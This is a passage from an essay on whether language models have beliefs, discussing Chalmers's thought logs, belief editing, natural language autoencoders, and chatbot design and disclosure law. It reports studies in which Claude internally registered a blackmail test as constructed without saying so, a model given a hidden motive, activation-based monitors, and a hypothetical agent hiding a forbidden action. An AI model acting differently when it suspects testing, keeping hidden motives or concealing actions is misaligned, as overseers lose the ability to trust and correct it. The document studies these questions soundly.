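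Believing something requires both representing it and acting on it to get what one wants. Goldstein and Levinstein call the evidence that models act this way inconclusive, and ask whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. Gemini's answers about the river suggest that they sometimes aren't. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) makes a stronger case for language agents, which use a language model to plan and act, and store their plans and observations as English sentences. If the grocer's chatbot kept a note that the shop shuts at seven and consulted it before answering, the note would be close to the inner sentences that Fodor took beliefs to be. But the note would have to produce the answer, and the studies of written reasoning show that this needs checking.

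Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that researchers try to read propositional attitudes directly from a model's workings. His ideal is a "thought log", a running list of a system's judgements and goals. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. In the grocer's chatbot, the concepts of the shop, being open and seven o'clock might be active because it believes the shop is open, because it wants the customer to believe so, or because it is supposing so for the sake of argument. If the log recorded the attitude as well as the content, researchers could use it to distinguish a mistake from a lie.

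Existing methods fall well short of this. Researchers have located the part of a model that matters most for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted that part so that the model produced "Rome" instead. The model then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if they had changed a belief. But it did not name the Eiffel Tower when given the words "Rome has a tower called". People who denied that Stich's Mrs. T still believed McKinley was assassinated might deny, for the same reason, that this model believes the tower is in Rome.

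Chalmers accepts the Churchlands' point that belief and desire are crude notions, and expects researchers to refine or replace them as they learn more. He also allows for "generalised" attitudes that don't require a mind, so that even a thermostat can represent the temperature and have a goal. If this work succeeds, engineers may end up with a better vocabulary than folk psychology for explaining machines. That would be a small working example of what Churchland hoped for, and researchers could see whether people who had mastered the new terms still thought of the machine as believing things.

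### Turning activations into sentences

For now, the most readable tools translate activations into ordinary English. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains how one of them works:

1. Researchers take an activation from the model they want to study.
2. One copy of the model writes a description of the activation.
3. Another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone.
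4. Training rewards both copies according to how closely the reconstruction matches the original.

The tool's descriptions are useless at first but become more informative with training. In a test of whether Claude would blackmail an engineer, the tool produced the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had written nothing like it. Similar descriptions appeared on 26 per cent of the problems in a standard coding test, compared with less than 1 per cent of the real conversations that Anthropic examined. Researchers also gave a model a hidden motive and had an automated investigator look for it. The investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the tool and less than 3 per cent without it.

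The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text the model was processing. Anyone can find that kind of error by checking the text, but it is much harder to tell when a description attributes to the model a thought it didn't have. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Lindsey writes that translating activations into text is proving workable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

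Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in the vocabulary of folk psychology, and reports on their output use it too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being tested. This wording is not independent evidence that Claude has beliefs. The copy of the model that writes the descriptions learned English from people, who constantly explain behaviour by what someone thinks or wants, so it would tend to use those terms whatever the activations contained. Training also rewards any wording that leads to a good reconstruction of the activations.

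If a sentence about suspecting a test helps another program reconstruct an activation, the sentence probably still carries some information about that activation. But it is not yet clear whether the activation works as a suspicion would. Summerfield's group objects that a model can sort transcripts into tests and real conversations without knowing that it is itself being tested, much as an image classifier can recognise indoor scenes without knowing where its computer is. To answer this objection, researchers would need to show that changing the activation changes how the model behaves when it is itself being tested.

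Other tools don't produce whole sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved method for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. Because the method doesn't produce sentences, it is less likely to impose a human story, but it is also open to Chalmers's objection. A list containing "shop", "open" and "seven" doesn't show whether the grocer's chatbot was mistaken.

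### Design and disclosure

In August 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published an essay arguing that developers should build AI "for people; not to be a person". He thought companies could build systems within a few years that seemed conscious in every respect, though he saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious. He worried that many people would believe they were anyway, and would campaign for the rights and welfare of machines. He wanted developers to avoid giving AI systems signs of an inner life, such as claims to feel shame or jealousy, and to build in reminders that they are AI.

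Suleyman's proposal accounts for the tendency to see minds by changing what people encounter, so it doesn't rely on them to remember a fact. But the same design would hide the signs if a system ever did have feelings. Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and others argued in 2024 that there is a realistic possibility of conscious or robustly agentic AI in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for it. Eric Schwitzgebel and Sebo have since proposed that a system should prompt emotional reactions that fit its actual capacities and moral status. This rules out both a chatbot that begs a lonely user not to leave when it has nothing to lose and a bland manner in a system that can suffer. The rule is sensible, but designers can't fully apply it while nobody knows which systems have which capacities. They can already apply it to displays of feeling that exist only to keep someone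 talking.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen disclosure. California's companion chatbot law, signed in October 2025, requires a clear notice that the chatbot is not human wherever a reasonable person might think otherwise. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must repeat the reminder at least every three hours and suggest a break. The law also requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It exempts bots that only do customer service, so the grocer's bot would not need a notice.

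A notice of this kind helps keep people from mistaking a program for a person. It does less for the many users who know they are talking to a program and still feel that it cares about them. If knowing what a chatbot is doesn't stop people from attributing a mind to it, a label will change what these users say about the chatbot more than how they respond to it. The short video about how language models work, by contrast, changed people's behaviour but not their descriptions. Warning people about a specific failing may be more useful than reminding them that they are using a program. A warning that the chatbot often gets opening hours wrong would have saved the woman a walk.

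Showing a model's reasoning raises a similar problem. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a study in which people who couldn't check a model's answers saw them either alone or with its written reasoning or a summary of it. Seeing the reasoning made people trust both right and wrong answers more, so they accepted more wrong ones. Developers who show this text to be transparent may therefore be making their systems more persuasive without making them easier to understand. The group recommends checking the answer directly wherever possible, as one could check the grocer's hours by looking at the door.

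These measures guard against seeing too much in a machine, but people can also see too little. Suppose an engineer reads a log in which an agent appears to be hiding a forbidden action, and a colleague tells her that people see intentions everywhere, even in moving triangles. That is true, but it doesn't show whether the agent was hiding anything. Her impression may be poor evidence either way, so she has to investigate. She can rerun the agent with different instructions, remove the incentive and examine its activations. If she dismissed the impression because it was automatic, she might miss a real attempt at concealment.
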